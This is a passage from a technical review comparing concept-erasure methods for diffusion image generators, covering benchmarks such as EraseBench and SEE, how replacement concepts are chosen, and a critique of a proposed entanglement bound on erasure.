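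Many of the images that count as successful erasures are therefore broken. The table does not prove that unusual activations cause the artifacts, and the two are not closely correlated. G-SAE, for instance, had almost no vectors of normal length but the fewest artifacts. Keeping the detector and changing the edit provides stronger evidence.

### Replacing patches instead of steering them

Cassano and colleagues use the features only to choose which activations to replace. At each denoising step, their method marks the positions where the target's features are active, along with neighboring positions. It then overwrites each marked activation with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same image. If the target is a horse in a field, activations from the grass or sky replace the horse's. The UNet has just produced every replacement activation, so none has an abnormal length, and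 the method has no multiplier to tune.

The next table compares the two edits on the same features. The scores are again percentages for erasure of the target, recognition of other objects and recognition of styles.

| Features from | Steering | Replacement | Artifacts: steering → replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.2 / 85.6 / 74.1 | 85.4 / 81.1 / 86.6 | 57.0 → 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 / 91.4 / 88.5 | 91.4 / 91.9 / 98.0 | 49.8 → 15.5 |
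| G-SAE | 78.1 / 96.1 / 95.6 | 94.0 / 96.1 / 95.9 | 43.1 → 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo | 13.9 / 85.6 / not tested | 14.4 / 86.1 / not tested | 61.0 → 8.0 |

Replacement reduced artifacts in all four cases. When people had a preference, they chose its images over SAEmnesia's in 95.5% of comparisons. In most of the remaining comparisons, they rated both images as bad.

With G-SAE's features, replacement averaged 95.33%, 3.82 points above SAEmnesia, the best earlier autoencoder method in the comparison. Part of that lead comes from using different features. With the features held fixed, replacing patches instead of steering raised the average by about 2 points for SAeUron and SAEmnesia and by 5.4 points for G-SAE. SalUn, which uses no autoencoder, was about a point behind the best result.

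SAEParate still uses steering and averaged 95.1% in its own paper, so steering may work better when features are well separated. Its multipliers are only −0.1 for many objects, which may keep activations closer to normal. But neither paper measured how often SAEParate causes artifacts.

Replacement also tests the detector, since the object stays in the picture if the detector misses much of it, and other objects are erased if the detector responds to them too. With G-SAE's features, 94.0% of targets were removed and 96.1% of other objects were still recognized. SAeUron's features covered the object less completely. Its erasure score was 85.4% when it replaced the marked positions and their neighbors, but 49.1% when it replaced only the marked positions, presumably because traces of the object remained around its edges.

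Results also varied between objects. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the autoencoder detects each concept.

Erasure failed differently on SDXL Turbo. Replacement made the images much cleaner, but the target was still recognizable in about 86% of them. The detector may have missed the object, or other layers may have reintroduced it from the prompt. The benchmark's classifiers were also trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, so they are less reliable on SDXL Turbo's. Whatever the reason, keeping activations within their normal range was not enough to erase the object.

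Replacement was no more resistant to attack than steering. With SAEmnesia's features, adversarial prompts reduced the erasure score to 56.2% for replacement and 57.5% for steering. With SAeUron's features, they reduced it to 28.3% and 34.2%, respectively.

Of the four claims about disentanglement, these experiments give good evidence that concepts can be detected and that most of the benchmark's 20 objects can be told apart. They do not establish that concepts can be edited independently. Replacing a patch discards everything in its activation, so the method never has to separate the horse from anything else at the same position. If someone is riding the horse, the rider's legs may disappear too, and if the horse features also respond to a donkey, the method will replace the donkey with grass. UnlearnCanvas tests neither case, because its prompts name only one object at a time and its 20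 objects do not include donkeys.

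## EraseBench and SEE: what erasure damages and what it misses

Few of the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas are closely related, and many other tests erase a concept and then check concepts that have little in common with it. EraseBench and SEE, two benchmarks from 2025, include concepts that are close to the erased one but should be preserved. Both evaluate only the finished images, so they can reveal that two concepts are entangled but not where in the model this happens.

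### EraseBench: four kinds of neighbor

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts. Language models and ImageNet's class hierarchy supplied groups of related concepts, and people removed the concepts that image generators struggled to draw. Each group contains a target concept to erase, paraphrases that should disappear with it, and neighboring concepts that should remain.

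| Link | Example of a target | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | Horse | Mule, donkey, llama, tapir |
| Similar style | Van Gogh | Cézanne, Émile Bernard |
| Same broader category | Goldfish | Guppy, clownfish |
| Customary pair | Lock | Key |

(The paper calls the third link "subset-superset", but a goldfish and a guppy are two members of one category.)

The team erased each target from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods: ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. Receler adds small trained layers after the cross-attention layers to remove the target from their output. AdvUnlearn uses ESD's training objective but also searches for prompts that bring the target back and trains against them. For methods that need a replacement concept, the team used the empty prompt. The team then generated ten images per prompt, with more than ten prompts per concept, and used CLIP to identify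 the concept in each image.

The table shows how often CLIP recognized the target, its paraphrases and its neighbors, in percent. For artists, the paraphrases describe the style without naming the painter.

| Method | Similar objects: target / paraphrases / neighbors | Artists: target / paraphrases / neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 / 90.2 / 85.0 | 72.3 / 80.7 / 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 / 50.5 / 65.9 | 15.1 / 61.9 / 40.3 |
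| UCE | 41.8 / 68.3 / 82.7 | 21.1 / 52.2 / 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 / 20.0 / 65.4 | 8.7 / 45.3 / 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 / 37.7 / 66.4 | 20.2 / 36.7 / 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 / 39.1 / 64.3 | 14.5 / 37.4 / 27.4 |

UCE hardly affected similar objects but left the target recognizable in 41.8% of images. The other four methods removed the target much better, but each lost about 19 to 21 points on similar objects. Losses this close from such different methods suggest that overlap inside the model causes part of the damage. The choice of method also matters, since losses on neighboring artists ranged from 8 points for UCE to 46 for Receler.

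Erasure also damaged concepts that look nothing like the target. Erasing locks reduced recognition of keys from 98% to 83% under UCE, 50% under MACE and 30% under Receler. Locks and keys often appear together in pictures and captions, which may be why the model links them.

### Erasing cats

Amara and colleagues give full results for a few targets. These are the percentages for "cat":

| Concept | Original | ESD | UCE | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
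|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (target) | 100 | 14 | 47 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Kitten (paraphrase) | 100 | 29 | 73 | 2 | 31 | 87 |
| Tabby (paraphrase) | 99 | 38 | 56 | 5 | 18 | 19 |
| British shorthair (paraphrase) | 90 | 47 | 64 | 14 | 45 | 37 |
| Lynx (neighbor) | 94 | 75 | 69 | 12 | 69 | 74 |
| Tiger (neighbor) | 100 | 94 | 90 | 27 | 86 | 99 |
| Panther (neighbor) | 84 | 42 | 68 | 15 | 45 | 77 |
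| Hot air balloon (unrelated) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| House (unrelated) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Receler removed the cat and most of its wild relatives. AdvUnlearn kept tigers almost perfectly but also kept most kittens. Neither method separated domestic cats from other cats. Tigers did best of the three neighbors under every method. The panther, which the original model drew least reliably, had its score fall by half under ESD.

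The unrelated concepts stayed at 100% throughout. A balloon can lose detail and still be recognizable, so this score doesn't rule out some damage, but the contrast with the panther is large.

UCE's good average on neighbors hides some heavy losses. When it erased goats, recognition of sheep fell from 99% to 37%.

### Worse images, and the price of protecting neighbors

A neighbor can also remain recognizable but look worse. Amara and colleagues scored the images with a model trained on human feedback, which gives higher scores to images with fewer visible flaws. After they erased cats, this score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 under UCE, 73.5 under MACE and 74.6 under AdvUnlearn. UCE scored lowest even though it had kept similar objects the most recognizable on average. For goats, locks and goldfish, scores fell by between 6 and 19 points across the three methods.

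Human judgments are consistent with these results. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images of kept concepts, with one image in each pair from the original model and the other from a model edited with UCE. They tended to prefer the original model's images for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. Their answers were closer to neutral on how well the images matched the text.

The team then tried to prevent the damage by adding neighbors such as tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve while erasing cats. Images of these neighbors improved, though some distortions remained, and cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. Listing a house, an elephant and a boat did not prevent the distortions. The evidence consists of selected images, but it agrees with the horse calculations and with the results for CARE and CASE, where listing close neighbors also weakened the erasure.

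Erasing a target together with its paraphrases preserved similar objects better than erasing the target alone, with scores of 78.3 and 71.9 respectively. Adding unrelated targets instead of paraphrases gave 71.4. The paper does not explain why erasing more words for cats, for example, would do less damage to tigers.

### SEE: objects with attributes

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* introduced the second benchmark, SEE (Side Effect Evaluation). Its prompts combine 79 everyday objects with three attributes: size (small, medium or large), color (red, green or blue) and material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Any attribute can be left out, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for 5,056 in total.

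SEE tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating four images per prompt. Five of the methods appeared earlier, and the sixth, SPM, adds a small adapter to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. SEE checked the results with CLIP and three models that answer questions about images. The four checks largely agreed, so the table gives only CLIP's percentages.

| Method | Target and its variants | All other objects | Erased category, prompted through its members | Attribute on the wrong object |
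|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 84.2 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 83.5 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 81.3 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 84.3 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 83.4 | 60.0 |

The first two columns come from the test on neighbors. If the target is "car", then "red car" and "large metallic car" should disappear too, and everything else should stay. The methods erased the target's variants better when the prompt was closer to the bare name. In one example, all the methods erased "bird" but still drew a red bird.

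Erasure did more damage to non-target objects that were closer to the target. This held for both measures of closeness, the cosine similarity between CLIP text embeddings and the number of attributes that differed. After UCE erased cups, recognition of wine glasses fell from 91% to 47%, compared with an average of 67% for all other objects. An edit can therefore damage related objects and still miss some variants of the target.

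Scores for other objects fell by a surprising 25 to 39 points, even though this column includes airplanes and giraffes as well as near neighbors. In EraseBench, balloons and houses showed no loss, and Gandikota and colleagues found none for UCE on unrelated ImageNet classes. SEE's harder prompts may explain the difference, since a request for a small green rubber giraffe could expose damage that a request for a giraffe does not, but the paper does not test this.

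Some objects were also harder to erase than others. After erasure with UCE, forks still appeared in 9.5% of images and teddy bears in 34.7%. With SPM, teddy bears still appeared in 85.9%. Forks look easy to erase partly because the original model drew them in only 37.3% of images, compared with 97.4% for teddy bears.

### Erasing a category but not its members

The second test erases a superclass such as "vehicle", then prompts the model for subclasses such as "car" or "red car" and checks whether the images still show a vehicle. Even with MACE, which did best, the erased category was visible in 81.3% of images on average, only ten percentage points below the original model.

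The benchmark has eleven categories, and two of them account for much of that small drop. All six methods scored between 57% and 66% for "kitchen" and "indoor", compared with about 89% or higher for vehicles, animals and furniture. "Kitchen" and "indoor" name places more than kinds of object, so it is hard to say what erasing "kitchen" should do to a fork.

An owner who erases "vehicle" probably wants cars to disappear too, so this is a failure of erasure. But it doesn't count against the disentanglement assumption, because the model's response to "vehicle" can evidently change while its response to "car" stays almost the same. "Cup" and "wine glass" are separate entries in the benchmark's hierarchy, yet changing one without affecting the other was much harder. Dictionary categories therefore don't reliably predict which concepts an edit will affect.

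SEE also tried to close the gap by erasing every variant of a target. For "couch", it erased the name and 63 variants with attributes. Erasing them one after another removed couches better than erasing them all at once, although models edited with RECE and MACE still generated couch-like objects. SEE measured only how well the target was removed, so the effect on chairs and beds is unknown.

### Attributes that move to another object

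The third test uses prompts like "an image of a wooden bench and a bird" and measures how often the bird becomes wooden after the bench is erased. This attribute leakage occurred in 35.0% of the original model's images, and erasure raised the rate to between 52.1% and 61.1%.

The size of the problem depends on the attribute. The next table gives the leakage rate for four of the methods.

| Attribute | Original | UCE | RECE | MACE | SPM |
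|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 55.3% | 66.5% | 76.0% | 71.3% | 73.2% |
| Color | 20.4% | 50.1% | 45.5% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Material | 30.2% | 39.8% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 60.3% |

Size has the highest rates, but it also had the highest rates before erasure, and it is hard to judge whether a donut in a picture is "large". Color gives clearer evidence because its rate at least doubled under every method.

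Attention maps suggest how this happens. In the original model, the map for "wooden" covered the bench, but after the erasure it moved to the bird. The edit removes "bench" but leaves "wooden" in the prompt, so the adjective still affects the image, and the bird may be the only object left for it to modify. The text encoder may also have copied some of "wooden" into the embedding at "bird", as it may have done with the shovel and the shed.

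The team also measured how widely attention to the target's name spread over the image. In an unedited model, attention is usually concentrated if the object appears and diffuse if it is missing. After erasure, the team found the reverse, with attention to "horse" scattered when a horse still appeared and concentrated when the erasure had worked. Methods that left more targets in the images also had more scattered attention.

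The UNet may generate the surviving horse from other sources, such as the end-of-text embeddings, and no longer use the word itself to place it. The paper reports a correlation and does not test this explanation, so scattered attention may be a symptom of failed erasure rather than its cause.

### How damage falls with distance

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, mapped the damage more systematically. They chose 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Within each group, they found neighbors by checking which labels a classifier confused. For instance, the classifier ranked "Clumber spaniel" among its ten most likely labels for 315 of 500 generated images of English springers.

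They then erased one class at a time by training the model to treat it like the empty prompt. The damage to class j from erasing class e is

Δ(e, j) = G₀(j) − Gₑ(j)

where G is the share of images of class j for which the classifier includes j among its five most likely labels, first in the original model and then in the edited one.

Strong damage stayed mostly within the erased class's own group. Erasing the English springer damaged the other dogs but had little effect on most vehicles and buildings. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), which were damaged whichever class was erased. The original model drew both correctly in only about 60% to 80% of images, compared with nearly 100% for most other classes. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the vulnerable classes were the bell cote and the projector.

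In a similar case from EraseBench, CLIP recognized guppies in 65% of images and clownfish in 100% before erasure. Erasing goldfish reduced guppy recognition to 39% or less under all five methods, but clownfish recognition stayed at 95% or more under four of them. How well a model draws a concept before erasure may matter as much as how far that concept is from the target.

Erasing class A could also harm class B more than erasing B harmed A. The cosine between two vectors cannot explain this asymmetry alone, because it is the same in both directions. In the closed-form edits described earlier, the asymmetry could come from differences in vector length, differences in the size of the intended change, or the layers that follow.

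The measure is lenient, especially for close neighbors. An English setter that now looks more like a spaniel may still have "English setter" among its five most likely labels. With stricter measures, Bui and colleagues also found slight damage to more distant classes.

### Choosing what replaces the target

Most erasure methods teach the model to respond to the target concept as it would to some other concept. Bui and colleagues kept the target fixed and compared the effects of replacing it with a synonym, two closely related concepts, a general term for its category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

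Synonyms did the least damage but also erased the target least. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. General terms, such as "dog" for "English springer", still harmed related classes and erased the target somewhat less completely. In all five groups, the best choice for preserving other concepts was a close relative that was not a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

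This may be because the UCE formula moves every concept along r, the change intended for the target, so a shorter r reduces the damage to the other concepts. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with horse as the target, no list of kept concepts, and a matrix that initially leaves vectors unchanged, zebra moves by 0.73 times the length of r.

| Replacement for horse | Length of r | How far zebra moves |
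|---|---|---|
| Donkey, at (0.8, 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Nothing, at (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| An unrelated concept, at (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.03 |

The replacement makes the intended change to horse smaller, and zebra moves less as a result, but zebra still moves 73% as far as the edit was meant to move horse. The concepts are therefore no less entangled than before.

Bui and colleagues' method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for a suitable replacement t during training. For a target e, it solves

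min over the edited model, max over t: ‖ε′(e) − ε(t)‖² + λ‖ε′(t) − ε(t)‖²

where ε and ε′ are the noise predictions of the original and edited models. The edited model learns to answer e as the original answered t, and to keep its own answer to t unchanged. The search over t pulls the other way. Making the first term large rules out synonyms, and making the second large favors concepts that the edit disturbs, which tend to be close relatives. The replacement can be a weighted mixture of words from a vocabulary.

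The team erased five of the ESD test's ten ImageNet classes at once and averaged the results over four such selections. AP is an earlier method that looks for vulnerable concepts and preserves them.

| | Original | ESD | UCE | MACE | AP | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased classes no longer recognized | 22.0% | 95.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Other five classes recognized | 78.0% | 41.2% | 23.4% | 47.4% | 55.2% | 73.6% |

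AGE kept the other classes almost intact, but these ten classes are not close neighbors. The comparison with UCE should also be treated with caution, because Deng and colleagues measured 71.9% for UCE on the kept classes in a similar test.

A harder test erased all 25 classes in the five groups and checked 75 others, a third of them similar to the targets. With a small hand-picked vocabulary, AGE kept the right class among the classifier's five most likely labels in 91.8% of images of the other classes, compared with 72.1% for ESD and 96.8% for the original model. But AGE removed the targets from the top five labels in only 68.6% of images, compared with 78.3% for ESD, so part of its advantage in preserving other classes came from weaker erasure.

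The vocabulary can also make the replacement too close to the erased concept. When ChatGPT supplied the candidate words, the search selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine" as replacements for "church", and churches did not fully disappear. Across five targets, the erased class dropped out of the classifier's top five labels in 41.8% of images with the ChatGPT vocabulary and 93.5% with the list of ImageNet classes.

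### SELECT: siblings as replacement and boundary

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives a rule for finding a replacement at the right distance from the target. The replacement should be a sibling of the target, meaning a concept in the same broader category that lacks the target's defining features. The paper's choices include a dog for a cat, an excavator for a garbage truck and Batman for Spider-Man.

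SELECT works in four steps, all before the erasure itself:

1. A language model proposes siblings.
2. A second language model measures how strongly each candidate evokes words associated with the target. SELECT keeps the candidates with the weakest associations, because a replacement that still suggests the target's usual surroundings may help bring it back.
3. SELECT puts each remaining candidate into ordinary prompts in place of the target and checks how natural the sentence sounds to a language model. The most natural candidate becomes the replacement.
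4. The next best siblings go on the list of concepts to preserve.

To isolate the effect of the replacement, Zhang and colleagues erased ten targets and varied only the type of replacement. The table shows the average relative drop in how strongly each kind of concept appeared in the images.

| Replacement | Drop in target | Drop in neighbors | Drop in unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
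| Looks similar | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| General term or empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Sibling | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Unrelated | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Neighbors lost about six to ten times as much as unrelated concepts with every type of replacement, which agrees with Bui and colleagues' finding that damage is local. Sibling replacements suppressed the target more than a general term or the empty prompt did, and damaged neighbors slightly less. Unrelated replacements suppressed the target far more but also did twice the damage to neighbors. Siblings had a real but modest advantage per unit of suppression. With them, neighbors lost 0.15 for every 1 the target lost, compared with 0.18 for unrelated replacements and 0.20 for general terms.

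In the main test, Zhang and colleagues combined SELECT with SPEED, a closed-form erasure method, and erased nine targets, including cats, corgis and bananas. CLIP recognized the target in 45.9% of images with the empty prompt as the replacement and in 0.5% with SELECT. It recognized neighbors at similar rates, 91.4% with the empty prompt and 92.5% with SELECT. But the test doesn't isolate the replacement's effect on neighbors, because SELECT also listed neighbors to preserve, while the comparison listed unrelated things like a piano and a toaster.

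The celebrity test allows a direct comparison of replacements because both versions preserved the same 100 people. With SPEED, recognition of 100 erased celebrities was 24.2% when "a person" replaced all of them and 12.7% when SELECT chose the replacements. Recognition of the preserved celebrities fell slightly, from 89.3% to 88.7%. With MACE, SELECT reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 2.5% to 1.6% and of the preserved ones from 79.0% to 76.9%. Better replacements strengthened the erasure in both cases but did not reduce the damage to the preserved celebrities.

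### Suppressed or removed?

Both benchmarks count a target as erased if it no longer appears when the model is prompted for it. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) applies a stricter test to UCE and ESD by lightly retraining the edited model and checking whether the concept returns. If a little training restores it, the edit had suppressed the concept but left intact much of what the model needs to draw it. Erased concepts often returned in considerable visual detail. Specially crafted inputs can also restore erased concepts without retraining.

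Light training can also teach an image generator new concepts, so the return of an erased concept after such training does not prove that the model had kept it. The speed of the return is more informative, especially when compared with how long the same training takes to teach a concept the model has never seen. If an erased horse returns much faster than a new concept is learned, the edit probably blocked the link between the word and the animal and left intact the features that horses share with donkeys. In that case, the model's ability to still draw donkeys is weak evidence that it represents the two animals separately.

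## The entanglement coefficient: overlap as a limit on erasure

In both benchmarks, erasure did most of its damage to concepts close to the target. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang and colleagues argue that some of this damage is unavoidable. They estimate how much a concept's representation in the UNet overlaps with those of other concepts, and use that overlap to derive the minimum disturbance that any thorough erasure must cause. If their argument is sound, this limit applies to future methods too.

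### Measuring overlap

The measurement takes the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the UNet, halfway through denoising, and averages it over all image positions. This gives one vector, Φ(p), for each prompt p. A concept's activation region is the set of these vectors for all prompts whose images show the concept. For example, the vector for "a jockey at the racetrack" is in the horse region if the model generates an image of a horse.

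To give each region a volume, Wang and colleagues thicken it by adding every point within a distance ρ. The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target's volume that other concepts also occupy:

κ = vol(target's region ∩ all other regions) / vol(target's region)

At κ = 0 the target has its region to itself, and at κ = 1 other concepts cover it completely. Such volumes are impractical to compute in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more, so the team estimates κ from samples:

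1. Run 50 prompts each for the target, ten likely neighbors and three unrelated controls. The 50 templates are the same for every concept, and only the concept's name changes.
2. Average each concept's vectors. A candidate counts as a neighbor if its average is close to the target's, with a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) below the 25th percentile for all pairs in the pool.
3. Set ρ to the median distance between two of the target's own vectors.
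4. Count the share of the target's vectors that have at least one neighbor's vector within ρ.

| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |
| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |

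(With 50 vectors, every share should be a multiple of 0.02. Four of these values are not, so they may be averages over several runs.)

Many of these neighbors are examples of the target itself. All five of dog's neighbors are dogs, and a mare is a horse. Mares alone cover 78% of the horse vectors, compared with 41% for donkeys, 30% for zebras and 22% for mules. If donkeys, zebras and mules were the only neighbors, κ would be between 0.41 and 0.81. EraseBench treated "kitten" as a paraphrase that should disappear along with "cat", but here it counts as a neighbor to preserve.

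The radius is also large enough that κ can count separable concepts as overlapping. Suppose ten horse vectors lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and so on up to (9, 0), and ten donkey vectors at (0, 2), (1, 2) and so on up to (9, 2). The horizontal position represents the scene, such as a beach or a street, and the vertical position represents the animal. The median distance between two horses is 3, and every horse has a donkey at distance 2, so the estimated κ is 1, even though the horizontal line at height 1 separates the horses from the donkeys. The real samples may well have a similar structure, because the shared templates place every animal in the same scenes.

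A stricter method, from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), draws a sphere around each sample that reaches only to its kth nearest neighbor in the same set. With k = 1, the spheres in the example have radius 1 and the overlap is zero. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) points out that even these spheres can overestimate a region's size around outliers.

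Concepts can therefore have a high κ and still be easy to tell apart. Probes in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) reliably recovered categories, including five animals, from the model's cross-attention maps. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) found that a linear classifier could largely separate classes of plankton using representations from another diffusion UNet.

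### From overlap to a bound

The bound links ε, the highest probability with which any prompt is allowed to produce the target after erasure, to γ, the largest average distance that the vectors of prompts for other concepts are allowed to move. A perfect erasure would have both at zero.

Let g(p) be the probability that an image for prompt p shows the target, and let g′ and Φ′ be the edited model's versions of g and Φ. The proof starts from two assumptions:

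- **Smoothness.** The probability can change only as fast as the activation does: |g(p) − g′(p)| ≤ L × ‖Φ(p) − Φ′(p)‖ for some constant L. The same must hold between any two prompts, within either model or across the two.
- **Minimum displacement.** A thorough erasure moves every vector in the target's region by at least some distance Δ.

For horse, the proof then goes as follows:

1. Take a prompt that always produced a horse. Its probability falls from 1 to ε or less, so by smoothness its vector moves by at least (1 − ε)/L.
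2. Assume that at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts have vectors in the part of the horse region that overlaps with other regions.
3. Assume that the edit moves these vectors by at least (1 − ε)/L too.
4. The remaining prompts move by zero or more, so the average over all prompts for other concepts is at least κ times that distance.

This gives the bound:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

To estimate L, Wang and colleagues compared hundreds of pairs of prompts that differed in the scene or the concept's name, using the original model. The probability never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. With L = 0.174 and ε = 0.05, a horse prompt must move by 0.95/0.174 ≈ 5.5. The bound on γ is then 0.81 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 for horse and 0.27 × 5.5 ≈ 1.5 for castle.

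The measured distances are similar in size. Six erasure methods moved the vectors of horse prompts by about 6 to 16 on average. TRUST moved horse prompts by 15.8, prompts for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and prompts for castles and cars by 3.1.

### Gaps in the proof

The second step relies on an assumption that the paper's appendix calls mass-volume regularity. It concerns only where prompts land, not whether an edit moves them. The proof needs the share of other concepts' prompts that land in the horse region, but the assumption equates this with κ, the share of that region that other concepts cover. The team's classifier has 64 labels besides "horse". If every prompt for horse's seven neighbors landed in the overlap and no others did, the share the proof needs would be 7/64, or 11%, far below the required 81%.

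The third step assumes that the edit moves every prompt in the overlap. Wang and colleagues justify this "by continuity", since the vectors for these prompts lie close to horse vectors. But a continuous edit can still move a donkey vector less than a nearby horse vector. The edit can also respond to the text, which differs between the two prompts even if their averaged activations are close together.

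By the first step of the proof, if the original model produces a horse from a prompt with probability q, the edit must move that prompt's vector by at least (q − ε)/L. For a mare prompt, q is close to 1, so the bound is close to its maximum of (1 − ε)/L. For a donkey prompt that never produces a horse, q is 0 and the edit need not move the vector at all. The smoothness assumption also keeps such prompts at least 1/L ≈ 5.7 away from prompts that always produce horses. The proof therefore forces a disturbance only for prompts that sometimes produce the target, which an erasure is supposed to change anyway.

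A thought experiment leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a perfect detector replaces every picture of a horse with a blank image. No horse appears, and pictures with only donkeys are unchanged. The smoothness assumption excludes this solution because the detector changes the result without moving the activation. The detector in Semantic Surgery and the gate in CPE are imperfect versions of the same idea, applied before the image is finished. They degrade pictures of donkeys when they misidentify donkeys as horses.

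The bound also applies to how far activations move, which doesn't determine how much worse the pictures get. Smoothness limits how much a picture's content can change for a given displacement, but it sets no minimum, so a donkey's activation could move a long way and still produce a good picture of a donkey.

Some limit on erasure may still exist. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses information theory to derive limits for a related task, removing an attribute such as gender from representations while keeping as much other information as possible. Experiments are still needed to determine whether erasing horses from an image generator must damage its ability to draw donkeys.

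### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Wang and colleagues erased each of the five targets with thirteen methods and used CLIP to assign every image to one of the 65 labels. They divided the edited model's score for each neighbor by the original model's, so 100% means no loss. The table shows these percentages for eight of the methods, averaged over the five targets. SEOT, by Li and colleagues, weakens the embeddings of the object's word and the end-of-text tokens. STEREO searches for artificial embeddings that bring the target back, then suppresses everything in the subspace they span.

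| Method | Target erased | Neighbors preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

(STEREO's results for the individual targets average 98.5% erased rather than 99.8%.)

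None of the thirteen methods averaged both above 90% for erasure and above 80% for neighbors. TRUST came closest, missing the second threshold by less than four points. UCE was at a disadvantage because the team ran it without its list of concepts to keep.

Every method in the table also damaged neighboring concepts more than unrelated ones, which scored above 85% under every method except STEREO. This pattern agrees with EraseBench and with Bui and colleagues' maps, and it doesn't depend on κ or the proof.

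The neighbor scores are harder to interpret. After erasing "dog", STEREO preserved only 1.8% of the neighbors and ESD preserved 93.5%. Those neighbors are puppies, labradors and other dogs, so STEREO's low score arguably reflects successful erasure and ESD's high score a failure to erase. Cat is a fairer test because four of its five neighbors (lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah) are other species. AdvUnlearn erased cats completely and preserved 72.4% of the neighbors, but the published average doesn't show how much of the loss fell on kittens, the fifth neighbor. If kittens had disappeared completely, the other four would still average 90.5%.

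### A jockey at the racetrack

The argument also rests on leakage, which Wang and colleagues tested with prompts that imply a horse without naming it. They took web captions that mention horses, extracted words that often appear alongside "horse", such as "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack", and combined these words into prompts. The original model drew a horse in 75.5% of the resulting images. The table shows the results after each method erased "horse".

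| Method | Erased when named | Horses from implied prompts | Neighbors preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 100% | 7.5% | 14.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 97.5% | 23.0% | 71.4% |
| SalUn | 95.0% | 28.5% | 39.4% |
| ESD | 80.0% | 33.5% | 81.1% |
| SEOT | 81.5% | 38.5% | 97.1% |
| SAeUron | 78.0% | 39.5% | 82.5% |

Horses return because the prompt "a jockey at the racetrack" doesn't contain "horse", the word the edit targets. Photographs of jockeys usually include horses, so the model has learned to draw them together. An edit that mainly changes the response to "horse" leaves this association in place. The same is true of the associations between roads and trees and between Paris and the Eiffel Tower.

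Wang and colleagues attribute both leakage and damage to neighbors to the same overlap. The table partly supports this, since the methods that leak least tend to do more damage. But leakage doesn't require overlap between horses and donkeys, because a model that represented the two animals completely separately would still show jockeys riding horses.

Some of the damage is also avoidable. SalUn did worse than AdvUnlearn in all three columns. Across the five targets, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which steers each denoising step away from the target, leaked in 0.5% of images and preserved 58.8% of neighbors. STEREO leaked more, at 3.5%, and preserved far fewer neighbors.

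*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) found similar leakage with descriptions of 79 everyday objects. One description of a dog begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". MACE reduced the share of images showing the erased object from 94.3% to 1.4% when the prompt named it. With long descriptions, the share fell only from 76.8% to 29.5%.

### Damage and the coefficient

If overlap limits erasure, neighbors should suffer more as κ rises. The next table shows the percentage of neighbors preserved under four methods.

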